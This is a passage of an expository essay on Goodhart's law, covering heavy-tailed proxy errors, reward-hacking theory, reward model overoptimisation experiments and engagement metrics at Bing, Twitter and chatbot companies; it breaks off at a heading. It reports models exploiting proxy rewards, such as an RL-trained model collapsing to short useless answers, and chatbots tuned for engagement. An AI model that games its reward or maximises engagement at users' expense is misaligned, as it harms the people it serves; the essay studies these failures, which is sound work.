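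Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail. If the score is heavy-tailed under the original model, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, while its average G is barely higher than before.

In this construction, the trained model behaves like the original, except that with probability 10/t it produces an output scoring above t. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, whatever t is. If scores have the same tail as the power-law errors above, the original model scores above 1,000 about twice in ten billion outputs. Raising that rate to once in 100 requires 0.17 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs requires only 0.0026 nats. The more extreme exploit requires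 less divergence because it can be so much rarer. If scores were normally distributed, raising their average by 10 standard deviations would require at least 50 nats.

This half of the argument assumes that the score has a finite mean and a heavy tail, that G is light-tailed, and that the score depends only on the finished text. It does not require errors to be independent of success. It shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case G might rise too.

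They also prove that if G and the errors are light-tailed and independent, and G has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises average G without limit. But they say independence seems not to hold in practice, so light tails alone don't guarantee this result.

Rényi divergence may work better than KL as a penalty because it more severely penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the trained model's outputs. In the example above, it is about 13 nats for the exploit that aims above 1,000 and 18 nats for the one that aims above 100,000, so the more extreme exploit now receives the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the average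 score finite for a family of heavy tails lighter than power laws. A finite score can still be misleading, but in their experiments the penalty also brought the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

### Is the strong form the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation. They use "strong" in the 2024 sense, meaning a negative correlation and falling G. They say this can be avoided only if errors have a thinner tail than success. They think that is unlikely, because human preferences are too complex to write down and the error can grow along the many dimensions that the score doesn't constrain. Because no one can tell in advance when optimisation will start to lower G, they call for a principled limit on it.

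They concede that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and that the tail of ξ can't be observed. The second concession weakens their case considerably, because it leaves no more reason to think the tail is heavy than to think it is light. Having many free dimensions doesn't show that the tail is heavy either, since the sum of many small independent errors is close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. A heavy tail needs at least one dimension along which the error can grow very large.

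The few measurements available mostly suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of outputs would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.03. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they measured the tail of M, not of ξ.

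Gui and colleagues address the question more directly, because they compare scores with verified success. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score succeeded less often than the average answer. But they had only 32 answers per question, and the effect of a heavy tail can take far more than that to appear. In one of their simulations, with errors drawn from a very steep power law, results were still improving at 512 candidates, although in theory selection must eventually fail.

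Measuring tails directly takes a lot of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used a standard index to measure how heavy the tails of toxicity scores are. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 31,400 prompts for each model.

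The evidence doesn't support calling the strong form a default, though it doesn't rule it out for systems that search harder than those in these tests. The case for limiting optimisation is stronger. Gui and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to certify that selection stays safe beyond the sample's size, which is a good reason not to optimise far past the range someone has checked.

### Ratings with a ceiling

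A star rating can't exceed five stars, so its average can't grow without limit, and catastrophic Goodhart can't happen in the form that Kwa and colleagues describe. They point out that capping a score also has a drawback. For example, a trading system that learns from capped profits has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

A bounded scale gives less protection than it seems to when a company selects the lessons with the highest scores. Gui and colleagues stress that this selection depends only on the order of the scores. If the company smoothly compressed minutes of use onto a scale from 0 to 100, every lesson would keep its rank, and the top thousandth would still average 0.53 on G.

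A hard ceiling is different because it turns the highest scores into ties. Suppose the top 4% of lessons by minutes all count as five stars, and the company chooses among them at random. Those lessons average 1.40 on G, and the company can't lower that average by selecting more strictly. If the errors were normal, the same ceiling would hurt, because the company would get the top 4%, averaging 1.52, when it could have chosen the top thousandth, averaging 2.38. A ceiling discards the differences among the top scores, which helps only when those differences are mostly error.

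The ceiling also makes errors depend on success. On the 0 to 100 scale, a five-star session has ξ = 100 − G, so among those sessions the error is largest where the student learned least. If G could fall far below zero, say because some lessons put students off mathematics for years, ξ would have a long upper tail even though M stops at 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility but call their discussion of it somewhat speculative.

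The meaning of a heavy tail is also unclear on a bounded scale. Zhou's toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and for some models many of the extreme scores bunch near 1. The estimates suggested very heavy tails on the raw scale, but the tails looked light after Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no ceiling. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which also uses bounded scores, uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum.

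The company can avoid the problem by checking whether its top-rated sessions succeed more often than those rated just below. A month after their sessions, it could test 400 randomly chosen students who left five stars and 400 who left four. Samples of that size would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points in the success rate. If the five-star group did worse, pushing ratings from four stars to five would probably be a mistake, however strongly ratings correlate with success across all sessions.

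## When further optimisation lowers the target

Heavy-tailed errors can leave the tutor company's top-scoring lessons no better than average, but optimisation can also do harm when nothing is random. Most tasks have several parts, and a proxy usually rewards only some of them. If the parts compete for time or money, raising the proxy takes resources away from the parts it doesn't reward.

### Paying for part of a job

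Economists identified this problem in employees first. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects how hard people work and how they divide their effort.

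In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. Suppose the employer can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) but not of higher-order thinking (task 2). If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The C terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much the teacher reduces effort on task 2 for each extra unit of effort on task 1.

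With perfect measurement, σ² is zero and the denominator is 1. The best bonus for an hour of drill is then the value of that hour minus the value of the teaching it displaces. Say an hour of drill is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of harder teaching, which is worth 3 an hour. The best bonus is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer should discourage drill even though it is useful and perfectly measured. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, which raises the best bonus.

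Displacement is worst when the agent can shift effort freely. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. Under a fixed fee, the builder is content to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between punctuality and care, so will follow the owner's wishes. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality shifts all the effort to punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus.

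This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, which makes it more relevant to AI, since a system in training has no income at risk. The closest equivalent to the fixed fee would be not training on the proxy. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks for a large bonus and another does the rest.

### Draining what the proxy leaves out

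*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying reward functions for AI as closely related to this problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), models it directly. In their model, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lower limit. People want more of every feature, but limited resources force trade-offs. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some.

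Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a two-feature example that fits the AI tutor well. Suppose a lesson has a score x for the clarity of its explanations and a score y for the quality of its practice problems. Learning is G = x + y, but students rate only the clarity, so M = x. The discrepancy is ξ = M − G = −y, which grows as the practice problems get worse. Preparation takes 2^x hours for the explanations and 2^y hours for the practice problems, the company has 20 hours per lesson, and neither score can go below 0.

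The company starts with x = y = 3, which takes 16 hours, and then tries to raise its ratings. It uses up the spare hours before it cuts any practice:

| Stage | Rating M (clarity) | Practice | Learning G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare hours used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Some practice cut | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Most practice cut | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Highest possible rating | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

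Ratings and learning rise together until the spare hours run out. At that point the lesson is close to the best possible one, which has 3.32 on both scores and G = 6.64. From there the company can improve clarity only by cutting practice, and each further gain in the rating reduces learning by more than the last. The final quarter-point gain in the rating lowers learning by 1.75 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower limit there. If practice, an omitted feature, were still above its limit of zero, the company could cut a little more, spend the time on clarity and get a higher rating, so the optimisation would not have settled.

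That doesn't yet show any harm, because the omitted features might not matter much. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of resources adds twice as much utility when spent on y as on x, so spending everything on y maximises both the proxy and true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem therefore adds a condition, which Neth calls Compactness. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns can ensure this, for example when each feature adds separately to utility and to resource use, the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, and the resources needed for a little more of it never become negligible.

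By the theorem, Compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually pushes utility to or below that level, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. If practice could fall to −5, for example because the tutor gave away answers and undid earlier learning, G would end at about −0.68.

### Which conditions carry the result

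Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't establish whether the omitted features can fall that far. If the company had started at x = y = 2, with G = 4, it would have ended at 4.25 and been better off. Practice can't fall below zero, which limits the damage.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility that has a lower bound. The percentage of new problems that a student can solve never goes below zero, so it fails the condition, yet a company could still ruin a tutor by that measure. Neth shows the same thing by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Compactness no longer holds, but the proxy still leads to a poor lesson because the curve doesn't change how the lessons rank.

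Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best attainable state has some omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy misses the best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. Actual Balance holds if the company starts at x = y = 3, because no lesson without practice gets above 4.25, but it fails if the company starts at x = y = 2.

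Actual Balance gives the right answer in both cases, but it comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. The first theorem already implies that practice ends at its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that every lesson with minimal practice is worse than the current one. The condition is more useful as a practical test, because the company can ask whether it would rather keep today's tutor than have the best possible tutor with no practice problems. If so, it shouldn't fully maximise ratings.

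The argument therefore rests mostly on the first theorem, which assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that optimisation runs to the end. It also assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for a rewarded one. This fails when the features support each other, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's complementary tasks. If students who practise more ask clearer questions, and clearer questions make good explanations easier to write, a company that cares only about ratings will keep some practice. The theorem also doesn't specify how fast optimisation proceeds or what path it takes. An optimiser that gave practice no weight could start cutting it before the spare hours ran out, and learning might then never rise.

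The size of the loss also matters, because better measurement costs money. Neth measures the loss as the difference between the best attainable state and the one that maximises the proxy, which is about 2.4 points of G here. If the company could measure and maximise learning itself for less than that, in the same units, it should do so. Maximising the rating lowers G by 1.75 points from the starting point.

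Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the company holds the omitted features constant, which stops it at 6.58 in the example. In the second, it keeps changing the proxy. At each step it works out which features currently add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, lets the optimiser trade only between those, and freezes the rest. Under the paper's assumptions, this converges to the best state.

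Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its importance, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests "chill optimization" instead, which means stopping when things start to get worse, then looking for a better proxy. It requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down. Even that is hard for the tutor company, which doesn't find out what students learned until a month later and may then have to work out whether its own changes caused a decline.

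### Why unhackable proxies are rare

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines an "unhackable" proxy, one that is safe however hard anyone optimises it. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

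It is hard to ensure that raising ratings never lowers learning, even when the ratings put lessons in the right order. Suppose a tutor can give three kinds of lesson, which earn 3, 2 and 0 points in ratings and produce 3, 1 and 0 points of learning. A tutor that alternates between the best and worst kinds averages 1.5 on both measures, while one that always gives the middle kind averages 2 on ratings and 1 on learning. Switching from the first tutor to the second raises ratings and lowers learning.

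Raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward because a policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If we draw policies as points whose coordinates are these frequencies, all policies with the same proxy reward lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different values of the proxy reward are parallel. The same goes for the true reward. Unless the two sets of surfaces are parallel to each other, they cross, and from any policy in the interior, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other.

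Skalse and colleagues conclude that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with the exception that two rewards that both vary can be unhackable if they rank all policies identically. A proxy that ranked all policies as the true reward does would be as hard to find as the true reward.

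A short list of policies is different, because it may not include any two policies with a harmful step between them. The 2026 paper also corrects a second theorem, which covers any true reward and any finite set of policies whose frequencies don't all lie on one line. In the corrected version, there is always an unhackable proxy that varies across the policies but doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. If the company only chooses among three finished tutors, each with one kind of lesson, the ratings above are safe, and so is a cruder score that only separates the worst kind from the other two.

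The definition also covers switches between bad policies that nobody would use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition that starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, as average speed does with short commutes. It counts as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The 2024 definition is also closer to what the tutor company needs to know, and like Actual Balance it compares the end of optimisation with today's situation.

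### Angles and early stopping

The same geometry helps explain when true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats the possible policies as points in a solid with flat faces, and each reward as the direction in which it rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

Training starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the proxy's direction. As long as θ is below 90°, true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and slides along it, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy still rises, but at cos φ times its full rate. In the worst case, true reward changes in proportion to cos(θ + φ), which is negative when θ + φ exceeds 90°. The path turns further from the proxy's direction as it meets new faces, so the risk that true reward falls grows with optimisation.

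Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. If the company is sure that θ is at most 10°, it can continue until the rate of gain drops to 17% of the maximum. With a bound of 30° it has to stop at 50%, and with a bound of 45° at 71%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grid mazes and randomly generated decision problems. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real products. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time.

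However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule covers every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it stops as soon as any one of them would fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but if the company sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the rule does no better than unrestricted training. Choosing θ well requires some evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgements.

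### Reward models and best-of-n selection

Nobody can map a large language model's policies this way, so researchers have measured the curve instead. They usually optimise against a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the language model. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

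*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the classic measurement, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its score the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

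They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.2 nats at n = 512 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. The gold score's gain over the original model followed a different formula for each method, with constants α and β that depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

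| Method | Gain in gold score | Peak | Gain back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | At 2 times the peak d |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | At about 2.7 times the peak d |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the other formula near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

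Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising the divergence during reinforcement learning helped no more than stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

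The normal errors in the lesson archive would only slow the rise in the gold score, so something else must cause the fall. The gold score was itself the output of a model, so the experiment shows one proxy diverging from another and can't show what happened to real task success. The answers' actual helpfulness might have peaked earlier or later than the gold score. The small models also learned from perfectly consistent labels, and human labels would probably have made them worse.

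### A steeper fall among small programs

When a computer can run the answers, success can be measured directly. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) uses 60 tasks, each with a hidden program made of four steps such as "add 1", "double" or "square". A candidate program's true reward is the share of eight test cases it passes when run. A learned scorer uses only the program's length, its steps and which steps are next to each other, without running the program. It is trained on 1,000 labelled random programs per task.

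A random candidate has an average true reward of 0.079. Running 2,048 candidates and picking the best raises this to 0.831. When the learned scorer picks instead, true reward peaks at around 512 candidates and falls to 0.104 at 2,048, while the score it assigns keeps rising.

The 2022 formula can't account for such a steep fall. It is a parabola, so if the gain peaks at d*, the gain at any other d is the peak gain multiplied by 1 − (d/d* − 1)². If the peak is at n = 512, d* is 2.29. At n = 2,048, d is 2.57, so the formula predicts a loss of only 1.5% of the peak gain. In a companion experiment that also drew 512 candidates at a time, the scorer's top choices averaged 0.154 in the first round. If the peak was near that value, the gain fell from 0.075 to 0.025, a loss of two-thirds. The formula predicts a loss that large only at almost 90 million candidates.

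A likely reason for the fall is that the test had only about 46,000 possible programs. The best-scoring of 2,048 candidates is therefore close to the top of the scorer's ranking of all programs, which may be where the scorer's errors are largest. With only 60 tasks, chance may also have exaggerated the fall.

A larger replication by Reddy M and Karmakar supports this explanation. They used ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and 120 tasks, and registered their predictions in advance. The predicted collapse didn't happen. True reward peaked at 0.191 at n = 256 and was 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop is 5% of the gain from a starting value of about 0.056, and the 2022 formula predicts 7% for the same peak. The smooth curve therefore fits the richer test quite well, though a flat line would fit too. With a stronger scorer, whose scores correlated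 with true reward at about 0.77 instead of 0.50, true reward was still rising at n = 4,096, where it reached 0.357.

They also tested LLM judges on real Python problems. One model wrote up to 48 solutions per problem, and two judges scored the solutions without running the code. On one benchmark, the weaker judge's choices earned 84% of the true reward of perfect selection when it chose from 2 solutions and 73% when it chose from 32. The stronger judge's figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. Perfect selection improves with more solutions to choose from, so these declines don't show that the judges' chosen solutions got worse. Gui and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the answers a reward model selected in their tests were rarely worse than an average answer.

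### Training against a fixed scorer

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger fall than selection did. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) for 400 steps on Python problems, using a fixed, deliberately simple scorer. The scorer's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. True reward, measured by running the code, rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model settled on very short, useless answers.

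The proxy probably didn't cause all of the collapse. When the researchers trained the same model on the true test results for comparison, its true reward also fell, from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460. Unstable training may therefore have caused some of the collapse. The gap between 0.063 and 0.460 is still large, but it is based on one run of each kind and a weak scorer.

In a third run, the researchers refitted the scorer every 25 steps, using the real test results for 10% of the model's recent answers. True reward ended at 0.397. The refitting resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep changing the proxy, but it didn't require the researchers to list the features the scorer had left out. When an LLM judge supplied the labels instead of the tests, true reward ended at 0.288. The judge's labels were off by 0.32 on average, so the scorer was learning from another flawed proxy.

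## Engagement and task success

Engagement is whatever a company's servers record as people use a product, such as session length, messages, clicks and return visits. Unlike the scorers Reddy M and Karmakar built, it isn't designed to predict whether a program works. Collecting it costs almost nothing and covers every user, but a high value can be a good sign or a bad one.

The log records the same hour whether a student stayed with the AI tutor because it was helping and they wanted to go on, because it hadn't helped them yet, or because it was hard to leave. A tutor can be hard to leave if, for instance, it ends every message with a teaser for the next topic.

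Suppose that out of 100 students, 30 give up after 5 minutes, 40 understand the topic after 20 minutes and leave, and 30 are still stuck after an hour. Session length then has an AUC of 0.5 for predicting success, because each successful session was longer than the 30 that students abandoned and shorter than the 30 in which they stayed stuck. Someone who knew this pattern could still use session length to separate successes from failures perfectly. But longer sessions are not generally more successful than shorter ones, so lengthening sessions is not a sensible goal.

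Data on coding agents suggest that a high message count can accompany either poor or good results. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied about 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source AI agent that writes software. When they read 20 sessions that users had rated poorly, they found people sending message after message to recover from failed tests and missing dependencies. But when they compared two language models inside the agent, sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer messages than sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, along with lower ratings and 16% fewer code pushes (uploads of finished changes). Chen and colleagues think users were giving up, and the ratings and pushes support this. The message count alone could equally mean that GPT-5 finished the job sooner.

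### A fault that made Bing more money

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a bug in an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users randomly assigned to the faulty version saw very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked more useful next to bad results. Bing's executives had set its share of all searches and its revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals, so a team that judged the test by those goals would have kept the bug.

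Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Total queries equal the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so a change can affect only the other two factors. Suppose a user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.5 but lead the user to skip one session, the total rises to 22.5, and the company sees 12.5% growth in queries.

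Sessions per user is the better guide to success, assuming that satisfied users come back more often, and it became a key part of how Bing judged experiments. Queries per session is harder to interpret because a fall could mean that users found their answers sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore advise minimising it only if users complete their tasks, which still requires a measure of task success. They also assume that a better experience will eventually attract more users, but an A/B test can't check this because it fixes the number of users.

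Queries per user may have been a reasonable measure of how much people valued Bing while the quality of results stayed the same. The bug changed what an extra query indicated. This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, although nobody had tried to raise the number of queries.

Higher revenue isn't always a bad sign either. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a test in which a new title layout raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. An automatic alert flagged the result because jumps that large usually come from bugs. But the increase held up in repeated tests, and the key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Nobody could have told this improvement from the fault by looking at revenue alone.

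### Impulsive and considered choices

Someone who uses a search engine usually wants to find an answer and leave. People who open a video feed often have no such goal, and may keep watching after they would rather have stopped. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that tries to benefit its users but sees only their behaviour, and show that such a platform can still harm them.

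In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side defines what is good for the user. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, under these rules:

- Each item is worth v on average to the considered side, as long as that side is still interested. The time it takes would be worth W elsewhere.
- After each item, the considered side stays interested with probability q.
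- With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking about it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", as with potato chips.
- The user visits the platform only if the expected benefit of a visit, including the effects of impulse, isn't negative.

A session therefore has two phases. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average that they want to watch. Then they watch p/(1 − p) more on impulse, gaining nothing from each and losing W. This gives

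expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.75 and p = 0, so that the user watches four items and gains 4. The platform can lengthen sessions by making its content more moreish (raising p) or by making it interesting for longer (raising q):

| Average items per session | Benefit if p rises | Benefit if q rises |
|---|---|---|
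| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the number of items is M and the benefit is G, the discrepancy ξ in this example is twice the number of unwanted items. It stays at zero as q rises and grows as p rises. Engagement climbs steadily with p until p passes 0.8, then drops to zero because the user expects to lose by visiting. A company that took long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would struggle to explain the drop.

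More detailed records of session length wouldn't help, because the length is the sum of two random waiting times, minus one, and swapping p and q leaves its whole distribution unchanged. With v = 3, a platform with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 gives its users a benefit of 7 per session, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75 gives them 1. Both would record the same distribution of session lengths, averaging five items.

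Content that appeals to impulse is often better in other ways too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v = 2 + p, with W and q as in the table. Engagement and benefit rise together until p = 0.5, where the user watches 5 items and gets the maximum benefit of 5. But engagement peaks at p = 0.88, where the user watches 11.5 items per session and gets no benefit. This resembles an extremal failure, since tests at low values of p would have given the company reason to keep raising p.

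Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive side (p = 0). Suppose a tutor can teach a topic in four short videos worth 5 each, or pad it out to eight videos worth 2 each. With W = 1, padding doubles the session length and cuts the user's benefit from 16 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is strictly worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while offering less value per item. They also prove that maximising engagement is close to optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, so whether engagement is a good target may depend on the product.

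A company needs other evidence to find out which kind of product it has. It could ask users how much time they had wanted to spend, or prompt them to take a break and see whether many leave immediately, which would suggest that impulse was keeping them there. It could also count visitors, because in the model the considered side decides whether to visit. In the example with v = 2 and q = 0.75, a user with better things to do (W = 1.5) stops visiting when p passes 0.57, well before the user with W = 1 does. A drop in visitors is therefore a warning sign when the remaining users' sessions are getting longer.

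The model is deliberately simple. Its users forecast their own behaviour accurately and never form habits, and the considered side is right by assumption.

### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gives people what they say they want. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, a browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted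 to see tweets like it.

The table gives the algorithm's effect compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD):

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
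| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the site than the chronological feed did. In the audit, users rated the algorithmic feed very slightly better overall, but its selection of political tweets worse. These effects are modest and the overall one is positive, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking is bad for users in general. Because it compared the feeds at a single point in time, it also can't show whether engagement was always a poor guide to which political tweets people value or became one as writers learned what the algorithm rewarded.

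Stated preferences are also a proxy, and Milli and colleagues provide some evidence that they can mislead. They built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore be worse for their understanding of politics than one that gives them what they click on. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side.

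The experiment may understate what a feed built on stated preferences could do, because the tweets for that feed came from a pool of only about twenty, half of them picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. Neither clicks nor survey answers show whether reading a tweet did someone any good.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

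Some companies have directly trained or selected chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case at Chai Research, which runs a social chat app. The researchers trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from user behaviour, then used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this filtering made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%.

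Because users stayed longer and returned more often, frustration like that at Bing is an unlikely explanation. But people also return to things they find hard to give up. *Blending Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper that also used retention to compare chatbots, says that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". It then adds average time spent per visiting user as a metric, which seems even further from what matters.

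*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at Meta on AI characters that people chat with in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team went through 15 versions of its model. Engagement statistics can't serve directly as a training signal, so the team trained reward models to stand in for them. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the main reward model learned from these rankings. Other reward models predicted user behaviour, such as whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team found most of these predictors too unreliable, but kept the ones for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up reactions, and used them to choose training examples.

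Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released to the public beat the baseline in week-long A/B tests. The best results were gains of 8.8% in what they call engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Violations of a character's instructions also fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so higher engagement came with some real improvements, although the team had trained for those separately. They assess their models on steerability, safety and engagement, none of which shows whether users were better off for talking longer.

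### Heavy use and well-being

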